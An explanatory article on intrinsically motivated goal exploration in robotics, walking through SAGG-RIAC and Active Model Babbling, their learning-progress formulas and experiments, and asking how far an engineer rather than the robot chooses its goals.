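# Goal exploration in predefined outcome spaces, and whether choosing a target is setting a goal

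## What goal exploration processes are and what the designer supplies

An intrinsically motivated goal exploration process (IMGEP) is a method for a robot or simulated agent to learn skills by practising without guidance from an outside reward. The agent picks a target, tries to reach it, learns from whatever happens and picks another. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Adrien Baranes, Sébastien Forestier and colleagues developed the method, largely at the French research institute Inria, partly to make robots learn faster and partly to model how infants explore. The phrase "intrinsically motivated" comes from psychology, where it describes activity people pursue for its own sake.

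*Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer, 2017) gives the example of a wheeled robot in a walled space with a ball it can push. The robot might first aim to move the ball one metre to the right, and then two metres forward. A rule in its program would produce both aims, without an engineer writing down either one. But an engineer did decide that the robot would aim for ball positions rather than the noise the ball makes against the wall.

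The developers say that the robot sets its own goals, but one can reply that it only selects among goals an engineer has already set. A third answer is that the question can't be settled without specifying which decision is meant, since choosing what to measure is a different decision from choosing where to push the ball next. Judging between these answers requires knowing fairly exactly which decisions the engineer makes and which the robot makes.

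### The terms

A *policy* turns the robot's sensor readings into motor commands. In the ball example, the policy is a neural network, and changing its weights changes the movement. A *roll-out* is one execution of a policy, which a controller stops after a set number of seconds. Each roll-out produces a trajectory, written τ, which is the full record of motor commands and sensor readings.

The robot uses that record to compute an *outcome*, o_τ, which is a vector of measurements describing what happened during the attempt. In the simplest version of the example, the outcome is how far the ball moved and in which direction. The *outcome space* is the set of all values this vector can take. It is called predefined because an engineer chose what goes into the vector.

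The *goal space* is the set of targets that the agent can sample, and each *target*, written g, comes with a *fitness function* that scores attempts at it. Often the goal space and the outcome space are the same set. A target is then a point in the outcome space, such as "ball one metre to the right", and the score is the size of the miss with a minus sign in front:

f_g(τ) = −||g − o_τ||

A perfect hit scores 0 and a miss by two metres scores −2. Forestier, Portelas and colleagues (2022) use this form in the journal article developed from the 2017 preprint of the same title. They call g a goal, but the word "target" leaves open whether g is the agent's own goal.

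Fitness functions can be more elaborate than a distance. In a richer version of the ball example, Forestier and colleagues give the outcome three parts: the ball's displacement d₁, the smallest distance d₂ that the robot kept from the walls, and the energy d₃ that it spent. A target then consists of a desired displacement d_g and two weights, α and β, and the score is

α·exp(−||d_g − d₁||²) + β·d₂ + (1 − α − β)·exp(−d₃²)

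With α at 0 and β at 1, the robot has to stay away from the walls, wherever the ball goes. With α at 0.5 and β at 0, it has to move the ball by d_g while spending little energy, and the walls no longer matter. An engineer writes the formula once, and the agent can generate quite different problems from it by varying d_g, α and β.

The 2022 definition is even wider, allowing any function of the trajectory that the agent can compute, for instance "go as fast as possible while keeping to a certain pattern of leg movement". The experiments in that article use only the distance form, so each of its robots had a much narrower range of goals than the formalism allows.

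### One turn of the loop

The agent starts with an empty memory and repeats the same steps.

1. It chooses a target from the goal space. The rule by which it does so is the *goal policy*.
2. It runs a movement that its memory suggests will come close to the target, usually with some random variation added.
3. It observes the trajectory and computes the outcome.
4. It scores the attempt with the target's fitness function.
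5. It computes an internal reward, a number that estimates how useful it was for learning to have picked this target.
6. It stores the attempt, updates both the goal policy and its way of picking movements, and returns to the first step.

Steps 4 and 5 produce two different numbers. The fitness measures how close the attempt came to the target. The internal reward measures whether the target was worth choosing. This reward can be based on how novel the outcome was, how much the agent's predictions improved, or how much its *competence* (how close it comes to the targets it tries) has recently changed. The developers mostly use the change in competence and call it *learning progress*. Suppose the robot once missed a target by three metres and now misses a similar one by two. The fitness is −2, but the learning progress is +1, so the agent has a reason to keep practising there. If the robot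 hits a target every time, the fitness and the learning progress are both 0, and the goal policy gradually chooses that target less often.

A second loop runs alongside this one and uses the stored attempts to train a slower but more accurate policy, which people can later use to make the robot reach a particular target. In the general pseudocode of Forestier and colleagues, this loop also updates the goal space from the data. They omit that step from the pseudocode for the version they ran in their experiments. The general architecture therefore allows an agent's space of targets to change with experience, but the space was fixed for the agents they tested.

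### Why a failed attempt still teaches something

Suppose the target is (1, 0), one metre to the right, and the robot knocks the ball one metre to the left, to (−1, 0). The attempt scores −2 for the target the robot chose. The robot can also use the formula to score the same attempt against any other target. For the target (−1, 0), the attempt scores 0, the best possible score, so the robot has learned how to push the ball one metre to the left.

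This works because the agent's own program computes the fitness. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, the reward usually belongs to one task, and the agent cannot find out what reward the same behaviour would have received in a different task. An IMGEP agent can later score an old attempt against any target without moving again. In the 2017 robot experiments, when the agent was given a new target, it searched its memory for the attempt whose starting situation and outcome were closest to the present situation and the target. It then copied that attempt's motor parameters, added a little random noise and ran the result. If the goal policy later picks (−1, 0.2), the old knock to the left is only 0.2 metres off and makes a good starting point.

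A related technique called hindsight experience replay also reinterprets past attempts as attempts at other targets, and uses them to train a neural network. Forestier and colleagues describe it as passive and offline. Their own agents reuse past attempts to decide what to try next, so the reuse affects exploration as well as training.

Reuse also makes impossible targets less harmful. In the ball example, the agent might sample a displacement of (100, 100) when the ball can only move inside a 10 by 10 square. No movement will reach that target, but the attempt may still push the ball somewhere, and the agent adds the result to its memory. Targets still differ in how much the agent learns from attempting them, because a movement chosen for one target tends to be less informative about other targets than movements chosen for those targets would be. If every attempt were equally informative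 about every target, the goal policy's choice of targets would make no difference.

### From exploring movements to exploring outcomes

Earlier curiosity-driven robots picked motor commands and observed the results. The argument for picking outcomes instead is based on redundancy, meaning that a great many movements have the same effect. *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (Baranes and Oudeyer, 2013) gives the example of a robot that explores movements and can spend its time learning ten ways to push a ball forward, when it would gain more from learning to push it in ten different directions. Many other movements have no interesting effect. With most settings of its network, for instance, the wheeled robot might never touch the ball.

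The problem gets worse as the number of dimensions grows. Baranes and Oudeyer report that their earlier method, which explored movements, worked only up to about nine or ten control dimensions. They then simulated an arm with 15 joints, where the space of joint positions and joint movements has 30 dimensions and the position of the arm's tip has two. The arm had to learn an *inverse model*, a mapping from a desired effect to a movement that produces it. They tested the model on 100 reachable positions and averaged the results over 15 runs. Choosing tip positions as targets gave significantly better results than choosing movements, even when the agent chose its targets at random.

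In that test, the engineers had chosen a target space that the arm could reach almost entirely. When they made the space more than nine times larger than the reachable area and used an arm with only 7 joints, random movements did better than random targets for most of the run, because so many of the targets were out of reach. A smarter goal policy fixed this within limits. Baranes and Oudeyer found their own architecture robust in spaces up to about 100 times the size of the reachable area, but it did worse than random movement in a space about 400 times the reachable area. They concluded that a human still has to set at least rough limits, so the bounds of the target space are among the things a designer supplies.

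### The lineage

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, introduced Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, which draws a robot towards situations where its predictions are improving fastest. This method still explored the space of actions and their consequences. On his project page, *Active learning and artificial curiosity for fast lifelong learning of sensorimotor skills*, Oudeyer credits another 2007 paper, Oudeyer and Kaplan's *What is Intrinsic Motivation?*, with the move from exploring actions to exploring goals.

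Baranes and Oudeyer turned that step into a working architecture, SAGG-RIAC, which they outlined in 2010 and published in full in 2013. It divides a single goal space into regions and practises in those where competence is changing. They contrasted it with earlier work in which the engineer fixed the space, a grid of target points in it, and the order in which the robot reached for them. Around 2010, other roboticists were developing a closely related idea called "goal babbling".

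Forestier and Oudeyer's Model Babbling (2016) replaced the single goal space with several, one for each object around the robot, so that it first picks an object and then a target for that object. The 2017 preprint gathered these systems under the name IMGEP and defined goals as reinforcement learning problems with adjustable parameters. The 2022 version redefined goals as fitness functions over whole trajectories. This definition also covers quality-diversity algorithms, evolutionary methods that collect many good but different solutions.

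Not every IMGEP has a hand-made goal space. *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (2018) addresses how to learn the representation of goals from data. The question of whose goals these are is most pressing when an engineer defines the space in advance.

### Who supplies what

The robot in the 2017 preprint shows how much an engineer has to supply before the first attempt. It was a humanoid torso with one working arm, facing two joysticks. One joystick controlled a toy robot that could hit a tennis ball, and the ball set off lights and sounds. Forestier and colleagues assumed a perceptual system that tracks 15 objects, some of which the arm could never affect. They also fixed the form of each movement, which lasted five seconds and had 32 adjustable parameters.

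They state that the engineer provides the representation of the goal spaces. A footnote specifies that the engineer provides mathematical operators, which the machine uses to generate fitness functions over its measurements. So no one wrote a list of targets, but every target the robot could generate was a path for one of those 15 objects. The 2022 article lists these handcrafted spaces among its limitations and adds that an agent could in principle learn the operators.

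The rule for choosing targets is hard to classify. An engineer writes it, but if it is based on learning progress, its selection on the 3,000th attempt depends on how the previous 2,999 went, so the engineer could not have worked out the sequence from the code alone. The table lists the rule under the designer and the selections it produces under the agent.

| Item | Who settles it | In the 2017 robot experiment |
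|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Designer | A camera for the ball, sensors for the joysticks and the toy robot, a model of the arm for the hand's position |
| Features in the outcome | Designer | Ten samples of each object's path during the movement, 310 numbers in all |
| Distance measure | Designer | Euclidean distance, divided by the largest distance possible in that object's space |
| Bounds | Designer | Every variable between −1 and 1 |
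| Rule of choice | Designer | In one version, pick an object by learning progress and then a random target for it |
| Which target | Running agent | One particular path for one object, such as the left joystick |
| When | Running agent | The order of targets over 5,000 attempts |
| By what movement | Running agent | 32 motor parameters, usually those of the nearest stored attempt plus noise |

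## How SAGG-RIAC chooses targets within one space

SAGG-RIAC stands for "Self-Adaptive Goal Generation – Robust Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity". RIAC, an earlier refinement of Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, divided the space of movements into regions. Baranes and Oudeyer applied the same procedure to the space of targets, which they call the task space. In their experiments, the task space is the same as the outcome space.

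### Two levels

An upper level chooses a target, and a lower level tries to reach it and learns from the attempt. The upper level makes far fewer decisions than the lower level. In one run with a simulated arm, it chose about 250 targets while the lower level made 30,000 small movements. The upper level receives only scores for how close the arm came, so it doesn't handle joint angles or motor commands.

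The lower level can be almost any method that improves a movement towards a given target and reuses what it learned for other targets. *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), for instance, combines the upper level with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The paper compares this combination with its own way of generating goals and reports that SAGG-RIAC explored the space less efficiently.

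For the arm, Baranes and Oudeyer adapted Schaal and Atkeson's Shifting Setpoint Algorithm. The program works out the next small step on a straight line from the tip to the target. It then uses stored movements from similar joint positions to estimate how small changes in the joints move the tip, and converts the step into a change in the joints. After the arm has moved, the program compares the actual step with the intended one. If the error is too large, the arm makes a batch of small random movements around its current position (20 in the first run) to improve the local estimate. The attempt ends when the tip reaches the target or when the arm has made 1.5 times the movement that the distance requires. The arm regularly returns to a slightly bent rest position; in the first run, it did so after every attempt.

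### From scores to regions

The upper level starts from the competence score of each attempt. For the arm, Baranes and Oudeyer used the size of the miss relative to the distance the tip had to cover:

competence = −(distance from final position to target) / (distance from starting position to target)

If the target is 10 units away and the arm misses it by 5, the competence score is −0.5. Missing a target 2 units away by 1 unit gets the same score. An arm that ends up farther from the target than it started gets the lowest score, −1, and any miss within a set tolerance scores 0.

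One score per attempt would provide feedback slowly, so Baranes and Oudeyer added two more sources of scores. They placed five subgoals along the line to each target and scored the arm on each one. They also counted every position the tip passed through as a target reached perfectly. Both additions produce many scores around places the arm has already been, so the program can identify the first reachable areas after relatively few targets.

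The program groups these scores by *region*, meaning a part of the task space. At first there is one region covering the whole space. For each region, the program looks at the last ζ competences, where ζ is an even number that the engineer sets, and compares the older half with the newer half:

interest = |sum of the older half − sum of the newer half| / ζ

Each half contains ζ/2 scores, so the interest is half the change in average competence. Baranes and Oudeyer call this change "competence progress", the earlier name for learning progress, even when competence falls.

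When a region has collected a maximum number of attempted targets, g_max, the program splits it in two. It generates a number of random cuts, each of which divides the region at one value along one dimension, and keeps the cut with the highest value of

(attempts on one side) × (attempts on the other side) × (difference in interest between the sides)

The last factor favours cuts that separate parts where competence is changing from parts where it isn't, while the first two favour cuts that leave enough attempts on both sides. With 50 attempts, an even cut gives 25 × 25 = 625, while a cut that leaves 5 attempts on one side gives 5 × 45 = 225. The program therefore chooses the uneven cut only if its difference in interest is about 2.8 times as large. Since the program splits a region whenever it fills up, the regions become smallest where the robot has practised most.

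### Choosing the next target

SAGG-RIAC chooses targets at random until there are at least two regions. After that, it chooses each target using one of three modes, typically with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%.

1. In 70% of cases, it draws a region according to interest and then picks a random target inside it, with every point equally likely.
2. In 20% of cases, it picks a random target from the whole task space.
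3. In 10% of cases, it draws a region according to interest and picks a target close to the one in that region where the robot has done worst.

In modes 1 and 3, the program chooses a region with probability proportional to its interest minus the lowest interest of any region. The region with the lowest interest is therefore never chosen in these modes, even if its interest is above zero. It can still get targets through mode 2, which lets the program detect if competence there starts to change.

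Suppose that ζ is 4 and that there are three regions of equal area, with these competences (oldest first):

| Region | Last four competences | Older half | Newer half | Interest | Chance when drawn by interest | Chance that the next target falls here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.8, −0.7, −0.4, −0.3 | −1.5 | −0.7 | 0.2 | 89% | 78% |
| B | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0% | 7% |
| C | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.025 | 11% | 16% |

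For region A, the chance when drawn by interest is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0 + 0.025), or about 89%. Modes 1 and 3 together account for 80% of choices, and mode 2 gives each region a third of the remaining 20%. The total for A is therefore 0.8 × 0.89 + 0.2 × 0.33, or about 78%. This assumes that a mode 3 target stays inside the region the program drew, although a target close to a border could fall just outside it. (The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

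So most targets fall in A, where the robot is still fairly bad but getting better. C gets far fewer, although the robot is much more competent there, and B gets only the targets that mode 2 happens to place there.

In the first paper on the architecture, *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration for Active Motor Learning in Robots* (Baranes and Oudeyer, 2010), mode 3 picked a random target in the region with the lowest average competence. In the example, that region is B, and its total chance of being chosen would have been about 17% instead of 7%. The current version already appears in *Bootstrapping Intrinsically Motivated Learning with Human Demonstrations* (2011). It still sends the robot to places where its competence is low, but only in regions where its competence has been changing.

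### Why falling competence attracts targets

Region C has some interest because the formula takes the absolute value of the change. If the program used the signed change, C's interest would be −0.025, below B's 0. Modes 1 and 3 would then pick B 10% of the time and never pick C. The robot would practise more in B, where it has never made progress, than in C, where it may be losing a skill.

Baranes and Oudeyer give two reasons for treating a decline in competence as interesting. The first, from their 2013 article, is that a robot's body or surroundings can change. If a part breaks, the robot may start missing targets it used to hit, and it should go back to see whether it can recover the skill. The second, from their 2010 paper, is that a decline can mean a region contains both easy and impossible targets. If the early attempts happened to land in the easy part and the later ones didn't,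 average competence falls even though the robot hasn't got worse at anything. More attempts there give the program the data it needs to split the region in the right place.

The absolute value also has a drawback, since chance differences between attempts produce interest just as real changes do. All of C's interest comes from one attempt that went slightly worse than the three before it. A larger ζ would reduce the effect of a single attempt, but interest would also respond more slowly to real changes.

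### The arm and its limits

The main experiment used the simulated 15-joint arm, which was 50 units long and moved in a plane. Baranes and Oudeyer chose the position of the tip as the task space and set its bounds to [0, 150] × [−150, 150]. The arm could reach less than one ninth of this rectangle. The program was given the bounds but not which part was within reach.

During the first 42 targets, the program concentrated on a small area around the rest position. Over the next 41 or so, it chose almost only places that the arm couldn't reach. This happened because the first cuts were imprecise and left slivers of reachable space at the edges of large unreachable regions. The arm had already done well in those slivers, so the regions started with high average competence, which then fell as the arm failed elsewhere in them. The fall made the regions interesting, and the extra attempts there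 allowed the program to separate the reachable parts from the rest. After that, most targets were within reach.

Within the reachable area, targets first clustered around the rest position and then spread outwards. Later they were concentrated closer to the base of the arm, where positions are harder to reach. By then, competence near the rest position was high and steady, so interest there had dropped. The choice of targets was only part of the reason for this order. Baranes and Oudeyer attribute the outward spread of competence to the lower level building on movements it has already learned, combined with the repeated return to a rest position fixed by an engineer.

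The program stops choosing many targets in regions where competence stays low. Baranes and Oudeyer describe this as the robot discovering its own limits, although the program doesn't compute a boundary. Interest is close to zero both in those regions and in regions the arm has mastered, so only the level of competence distinguishes them. The limits also depend on the lower level. This arm only tried straight lines, so it would have failed to reach a position behind an obstacle even if it could have gone around. Baranes and Oudeyer acknowledge that a better planning method at the lower level would make more of the space reachable.

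Whether this way of choosing targets helps is a separate question, which they tested by comparing SAGG-RIAC with three alternatives:

- random targets, with the same lower level
- random movements
- active exploration of movements, using the original RIAC

The comparison with random targets matters most here because it alone isolates the upper level. The measure was again how far the tip ended up from 100 test positions.

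When the bounds fitted the reachable area closely, SAGG-RIAC learned faster than choosing targets at random and became more accurate. Few targets were impossible, so its advantage came from spending less time on areas that the arm could already reach accurately. Active exploration of movements did worse than random movements, which Baranes and Oudeyer attributed to the fact that RIAC was not designed to learn inverse models of arms with so many joints.

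They then tested arms with 7, 15 and 30 joints in the larger rectangle again, some with segments of equal length and some with segments that got shorter towards the tip. They made this test harder by no longer counting every position the tip passed through as a success. SAGG-RIAC did significantly better than random targets with all the arms. For 15 joints, they report p = 0.002 after 200,000 small movements. The 2010 paper gives the same p-value for a 15-joint arm and specifies that it refers to the comparison with random targets.

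The advantage was largest when the task space was about 100 times the size of the reachable area, where SAGG-RIAC was the only one of the four methods that learned efficiently. Even so, it needed about 10,000 small movements to overtake random movements, compared with about 5,000 in smaller spaces. It also needed a new rule for giving up, because the old rule allowed longer attempts at more distant targets, and the arm would have spent most of its time on the most distant and least realistic ones. Baranes and Oudeyer added a condition that ended an attempt when several rounds of local exploration in a row had brought the tip no closer to the target.

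SAGG-RIAC also ran on a physical arm with 8 joints and cheap motors that had an average error of 20% per movement. The task space was everything a camera above the robot could see, more than three times the reachable area. After 57 targets, the program was choosing mostly reachable positions. This shows that the method can cope with noisy hardware, but the experiment did not compare it with other methods, so it is not evidence that random targets would have done worse.

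### The quadruped

The second robot was a simulated quadruped with 12 motorised joint rotations, three per leg. Each motor followed a sine wave of fixed frequency. The robot could vary only the size and timing of each wave, which gave 24 movement parameters. It ran each movement for a fixed time from the same starting pose, and the outcome was its final position and the direction it was facing.

Baranes and Oudeyer chose these three dimensions and rescaled them to the same range, which determined how much an error in direction counted relative to an error in position. They couldn't work out in advance how far the robot would get, so they set wide bounds of −45 to 45 for each position coordinate and a full turn either way for the direction. The resulting space was more than 25 times the size of the reachable part.

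The lower level couldn't work in small steps here, since the robot had to set all 24 parameters before it moved. Instead, the lower level looked for stored movements that had ended near the target and selected a group with similar parameters, because two very different gaits can lead to the same place and an average of the two may lead somewhere else. It then fitted a linear model to the group to calculate parameters for the target. If the result was no closer than the best earlier attempt, the program added random noise to that attempt's parameters, with more noise the farther away the target was.

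After 10,000 movements, the two methods that explored movements had covered positions from about −5 to 5 forwards and backwards and −2.5 to 2.5 sideways. Choosing targets at random extended this range only slightly. SAGG-RIAC covered almost twice the range forwards and backwards and reached 7.5 sideways, three times as far. Walking sideways is hard for this robot and rarely happens by chance. A method that keeps choosing targets near the edge of what the robot can do is more likely to find such movements. Of the three experiments, this one shows most clearly that the choice of targets changed what a robot learned to do.

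The accuracy tests gave a similar result. On 100 test targets spread over the reachable space, SAGG-RIAC had smaller errors than the other three methods after only 1,000 movements. Random targets came second and were significantly better than both movement-based methods by the end. Active exploration of movements was slightly better than random movements, unlike in the test with the 15-joint arm. Baranes and Oudeyer think SAGG-RIAC found the reachable areas quickly partly because they kept its regions small, limiting each to 30 attempts instead of the 50 they had used for the arm.

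### The fishing rod

In the third experiment, a simulated arm with four joints held a fishing rod with a flexible line. A movement had four parameters, one speed for each joint, and lasted two seconds before stopping abruptly. The outcome was the point where the float touched the water, and the program ignored trials in which the float didn't touch the water. Because the line is flexible, small differences in the movement can send the float to quite different places, and an engineer would find it very difficult to derive a model of the system by hand.

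Baranes and Oudeyer again chose the task space, a square of water from −3 to 3 in both directions. The float could land only within a distance of 1 from the base of the arm. After 10,000 trials in which the float touched the water, SAGG-RIAC had covered a large part of this disc that random movements had missed. The positions it reached closely matched the reachable area, which the researchers estimated from longer experiments. From 1,000 successful trials onwards, its errors on test targets, averaged over 10 runs, were significantly smaller than those of random movements.

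The errors rose slightly after about 6,000 trials. The robot had discovered new movements that took the float to places it could already reach, and its model temporarily mixed up the old and new movements. Choosing targets reduces this redundancy problem but doesn't remove it.

The published comparison for the fishing rod supports choosing targets over choosing movements at random. Because it doesn't include random targets, it can't show how much of the benefit came from using competence progress to choose them.

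### Who chose the spaces

In every experiment, Baranes and Oudeyer chose both what counted as a target and the bounds of the space:

| Experiment | Task space they chose | Bounds they set | Size compared with the reachable part | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm | Position of the tip | 150 by 300 units in the main run | More than 9 times | Random targets, random movements, active exploration of movements |
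| Physical arm | Position of the tip as seen by a camera | The camera's field of view | More than 3 times | No other method |
| Quadruped | Final position and direction | 90 by 90 units, one turn either way | More than 25 times | Random targets, random movements, active exploration of movements |
| Fishing rod | Where the float touches the water | 6 by 6 units | About 11 times | Random movements |

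The program could change how it divided a space into regions and how often it chose targets in each, but it couldn't add a dimension or change the space's bounds. The quadruped, for example, could practise walking sideways more often, but it couldn't start aiming for a certain speed or low energy use.

Baranes and Oudeyer state that their experiments assume a task space with few dimensions, and that an engineer may design it by hand, including the choice of variables. All of their task spaces had two or three dimensions. The method needs a small number of dimensions because it has to collect several attempts in a region before it can measure progress there, and the number of attempts needed to cover a space rises steeply with each added dimension. For robots that have to learn many kinds of skill, they suggest adding a third level, at which the robot would choose a task space before choosing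 a target within it.

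## How Active Model Babbling chooses an object and then a target

Forestier and Oudeyer's *Modular Active Curiosity-Driven Discovery of Tool Use* (2016) describes an agent that chooses a task space before it chooses a target. The agent controlled a simulated arm that could pick up two sticks and use them to move toys. The outcome of a movement was the path of every object in the scene, recorded as 93 numbers. SAGG-RIAC had worked in spaces of two or three dimensions, and Forestier and Oudeyer judged that no agent could estimate learning progress efficiently in 93, so they divided the outcome into one task space per object. The hand's space had nine dimensions (two coordinates and the state of the gripper, at three moments of the movement), and those of the 14 other objects had six each.

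The method is called Model Babbling because the agent learns a separate model for each object, which relates the agent's movements to their effects on that object. In Active Model Babbling, the agent chooses the object by learning progress. The only difference in Random Model Babbling is that the agent chooses the object at random. Forestier and colleagues revised both versions for their 2022 article and tested them in three settings.

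### Two choices

Learning progress affects only the agent's choice of object, such as the left joystick. The agent then picks a random target in that object's space, such as a particular path to the right.

Within a single space, Active Model Babbling tracks learning progress more coarsely than SAGG-RIAC. Suppose the robot has mastered half of the joystick's movements and is still learning the other half. SAGG-RIAC could separate the two halves and practise in the second, but Active Model Babbling has only one estimate of progress for the whole joystick. The general design would also allow learning progress to guide the choice of target, but the agents in the experiments didn't use it that way.

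The agent ignores the current situation when it chooses an object and a target. On the physical robot, the ball and the toy robot stay where the last attempt left them, and the agent measures their positions before it moves. It uses these measurements, called the *context*, only to choose a movement. This keeps the method simple, because the agent needs one learning progress value per object instead of one for each object in each situation. But the agent can pick a target that it can't reach in the current situation. Forestier and colleagues expect their agents to do worse in environments where each starting situation allows only a few of the targets, and suggest using a neural network that takes the context into account when choosing.

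Fitness is again the negative distance to the target, but the agent measures it only on the chosen object's part of the outcome. The agent also stores what happened to the other objects so that it can use this information for later targets.

### Measuring progress

After a test attempt, the agent looks for the earlier attempt with the most similar target and context. It then scores both outcomes against the new target and subtracts:

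progress = f_g(τ) − f_g(τ′)

Here τ is the new attempt and τ′ the earlier one. If the new attempt leaves the stick 0.2 from the new target and the earlier attempt left it 0.5 from that target, progress is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

With this formula, nobody has to tell the agent which objects it can affect. An object that never moves has the same outcome in both attempts, so progress is exactly 0 for every target. A cat that wanders at random will sometimes end up nearer the target and sometimes farther from it, so its average progress stays close to 0.

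The formula can also show progress where there is none. Suppose the agent hit both the earlier target and the new one exactly, and the two targets are 0.3 apart. Measured against the new target, the earlier attempt missed by 0.3, so the agent records progress of 0.3 without having improved. This effect shrinks as earlier targets fill the space, but at first a large space can seem promising partly because it is large. The 2016 version avoided this by comparing each outcome with its own target, but it then had to compare misses at two different targets.

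In 80% of attempts, the agent varies a stored movement to try to discover something new, and doesn't update its progress estimate. In the other 20%, it runs the best movement it knows without variation and updates the estimate. If it also measured progress on the varied attempts, it couldn't distinguish a lack of skill from the effect of the variation. In the simulated arm's environment, the sticks and toys start from the same positions every time, so repeating a movement reproduces its result. Progress there means that the agent has stored a better movement since the last similar target.

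The agent keeps a running average of progress for each object. Forestier and Oudeyer gave each new value a weight of 1/1000 in 2016, so a value of 0.3 would raise an average of 0 to only 0.0003. The agent therefore needs many attempts to start favouring an object, and many more to stop.

### Choosing the object

Choosing an object is a bandit problem, named after the slot machine. A player faces several machines with unknown payoffs and has to divide their plays between trying them out and using the best one found so far. Here the machines are objects and the payoff is learning progress, which changes as the agent learns.

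In 20% of cases, the agent picks an object at random (10% in the 2016 version). In the other 80%, the chance of picking an object is proportional to its average progress. With N objects, the total chance for object k is

0.2 × 1/N + 0.8 × (average progress for k) / (sum of the averages)

Forestier and colleagues used this rule in the two simulated settings. For the physical robot, they made the 80% part proportional to exp(average progress for k / sum of the averages), and set it to 0 for any object whose average wasn't positive.

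Suppose there are 15 objects, and average progress is 0.10 for the hand, 0.30 for a stick and 0 for everything else. The hand accounts for a quarter of the total, so under the first rule its chance of being chosen is 0.2/15 + 0.8 × 0.25, or about 21%.

| Object | Average progress | Chance in the simulated settings | Chance under the physical robot's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.10 | 21% | 32% |
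| Stick | 0.30 | 61% | 51% |
| Each of the other 13 | 0 | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The agent spends most of its attempts on the stick but continues to spend about 17% on the other 13 objects combined. Without those attempts, it would never notice that it could now move a toy it couldn't move before.

The physical robot's rule spreads practice more evenly than the rule for the simulated settings. As long as no average is negative, the exponential lies between 1 and about 2.7, so an object with very little progress still gets more than a third of the weight of the best one. An object that moves at random can have a slightly positive average by chance, and the robot's rule would then give it a good deal of practice, while the other rule would give it almost none.

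Unlike in SAGG-RIAC, falling competence on the physical robot doesn't lead to more practice. An object with negative average progress is chosen only at the random rate of 1.3%, so the robot rarely returns to a skill it is losing. The 2016 paper is inconsistent about this, because its equation for progress keeps the sign but its pseudocode takes the absolute value.

### From a target to a movement

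The agent finds a starting movement using the same memory search as the 2017 robot, which ignores what happened to every object except the chosen one. If the target involves nudging a joystick, the agent can start from a movement that nudged it slightly to the right, even if that movement also flung the hand far to the left. The search takes little enough computation that a Raspberry Pi 3, a small hobbyist computer, could run the whole experiment with the physical robot.

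In 2016, Forestier and Oudeyer also tried a more elaborate method that fitted a local linear model to the ten nearest attempts and searched for the movement with the best predicted outcome. They divided each reachable toy's space into a million cells and counted how many the agent had reached after 100,000 attempts. With Active Model Babbling and no noise in the environment, the median was 536 cells with the simple search and 870 with the linear model. So the way the agent turns targets into movements affects how much it discovers, even if the rule for choosing objects stays the same.

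The agent then varies the movement it found. Adding noise to all the motor parameters can make the agent miss a tool. If the agent grips a stick halfway through the stored movement and then swings it to the left, a small change at the beginning can make the gripper close beside the handle, and the agent learns nothing about the stick from that attempt.

Forestier and colleagues solved this with *stepping-stone preserving mutation*. The agent finds the moment when the target object started to move in the stored attempt. It keeps the motor parameters before that moment unchanged and adds noise only to the later ones. If the target is for the stick, the arm grips the stick as before and then moves it differently. If the target is for a toy, the arm also reaches the toy as before, and the variation starts when the toy moves.

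Forestier and colleagues compared the new mutation with ordinary mutation in 50 runs of the simulated arm. By the end, agents using the new mutation moved the magnetic stick in 95% of the attempts in which they were practising with it, compared with 7% for agents using ordinary mutation. For the toy that this stick can move, the figures were 53% and 0.9%. In a set of 100 runs, they also measured the share of possible final positions that each object had reached. The median for the stick was 62% with the new mutation and 13% without it.

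The designers built some knowledge about tools into the agent, although they didn't tell it which objects were tools. They assumed that the interesting part of a movement begins when the object starts to move. This works well for an arm that has to grip something first, but it also means the agent rarely looks for new ways to grip a stick while practising with it. It has to find them while practising on something else, such as the hand.

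### The three settings

The first setting is a later version of the 2016 simulation. An arm with three joints and a gripper moves in a plane. It can pick up a stick with a magnet at the end and another with Velcro. There are three magnetic toys and three Velcro toys, but only one of each kind is within reach of its stick. Four black squares never move, and a cat and a dog move at random. Ten of the 15 objects are therefore distractors, which the agent perceives but can't affect.

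The second setting is a small course in the video game Minecraft. The agent has ten seconds to cross an arena with water holes that it can't climb out of. It can pick up a shovel, which is useless, or a pickaxe, which breaks the diamond blocks farther ahead. A cart sits behind the blocks on rails with a slope at either end. The agent has to keep pushing the cart to get it up a slope, because running into it at full speed isn't enough. Three flowers are distractors. A neural network controls the agent's movements, and the program changes the network's weights by mutation instead of the usual training.

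The third is the physical setup with the joysticks, the toy robot and the ball. The learner is a Poppy Torso, an open-source robot with 3D-printed parts, and it uses a four-jointed arm with a hook at the end. The right joystick controls the toy robot, and the left one controls nothing. A ring of lights comes on if the ball rolls fast enough, and if the ball touches the edge of the arena, it triggers a sound whose pitch depends on its position. The distractors are two other toy robots that move at random and six things that never move, including the learner's own disabled right hand.

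| | Simulated arm | Minecraft cart | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor parameters | 20 | 1,411 | 20 |
| Goal spaces | 15 | 8 | 15 |
| Of these, for distractors | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Numbers in the outcome | 31 for final positions, 155 for paths | 18 | 310 |
| Attempts per run | 100,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |

The designers also had to decide whether a target should be an object's final position or its whole path. For the physical robot they chose paths, because the joysticks spring back by themselves, so their final position contains no information about what the robot did. This choice affected what the robot practised. Its progress with the hand stayed high throughout the run, whereas the simulated arm's progress with its hand fell in runs that used final positions. Forestier and colleagues think the robot's progress stayed high because the hand has so many possible paths, a great many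 of which are about equally easy to learn.

### How one object leads to the next

All three settings contain chains of objects in which the agent needs one to get to the next. Forestier and colleagues measured how often practice with one object happened to move another:

| Setting | The agent was practising with | What it also moved | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm | Its hand | Magnetic stick | About 1.5% |
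| | Magnetic stick | Magnetic toy | About 0.1% |
| Minecraft cart | Its own position | Pickaxe | About 10% |
| | Pickaxe | Blocks | About 1% |
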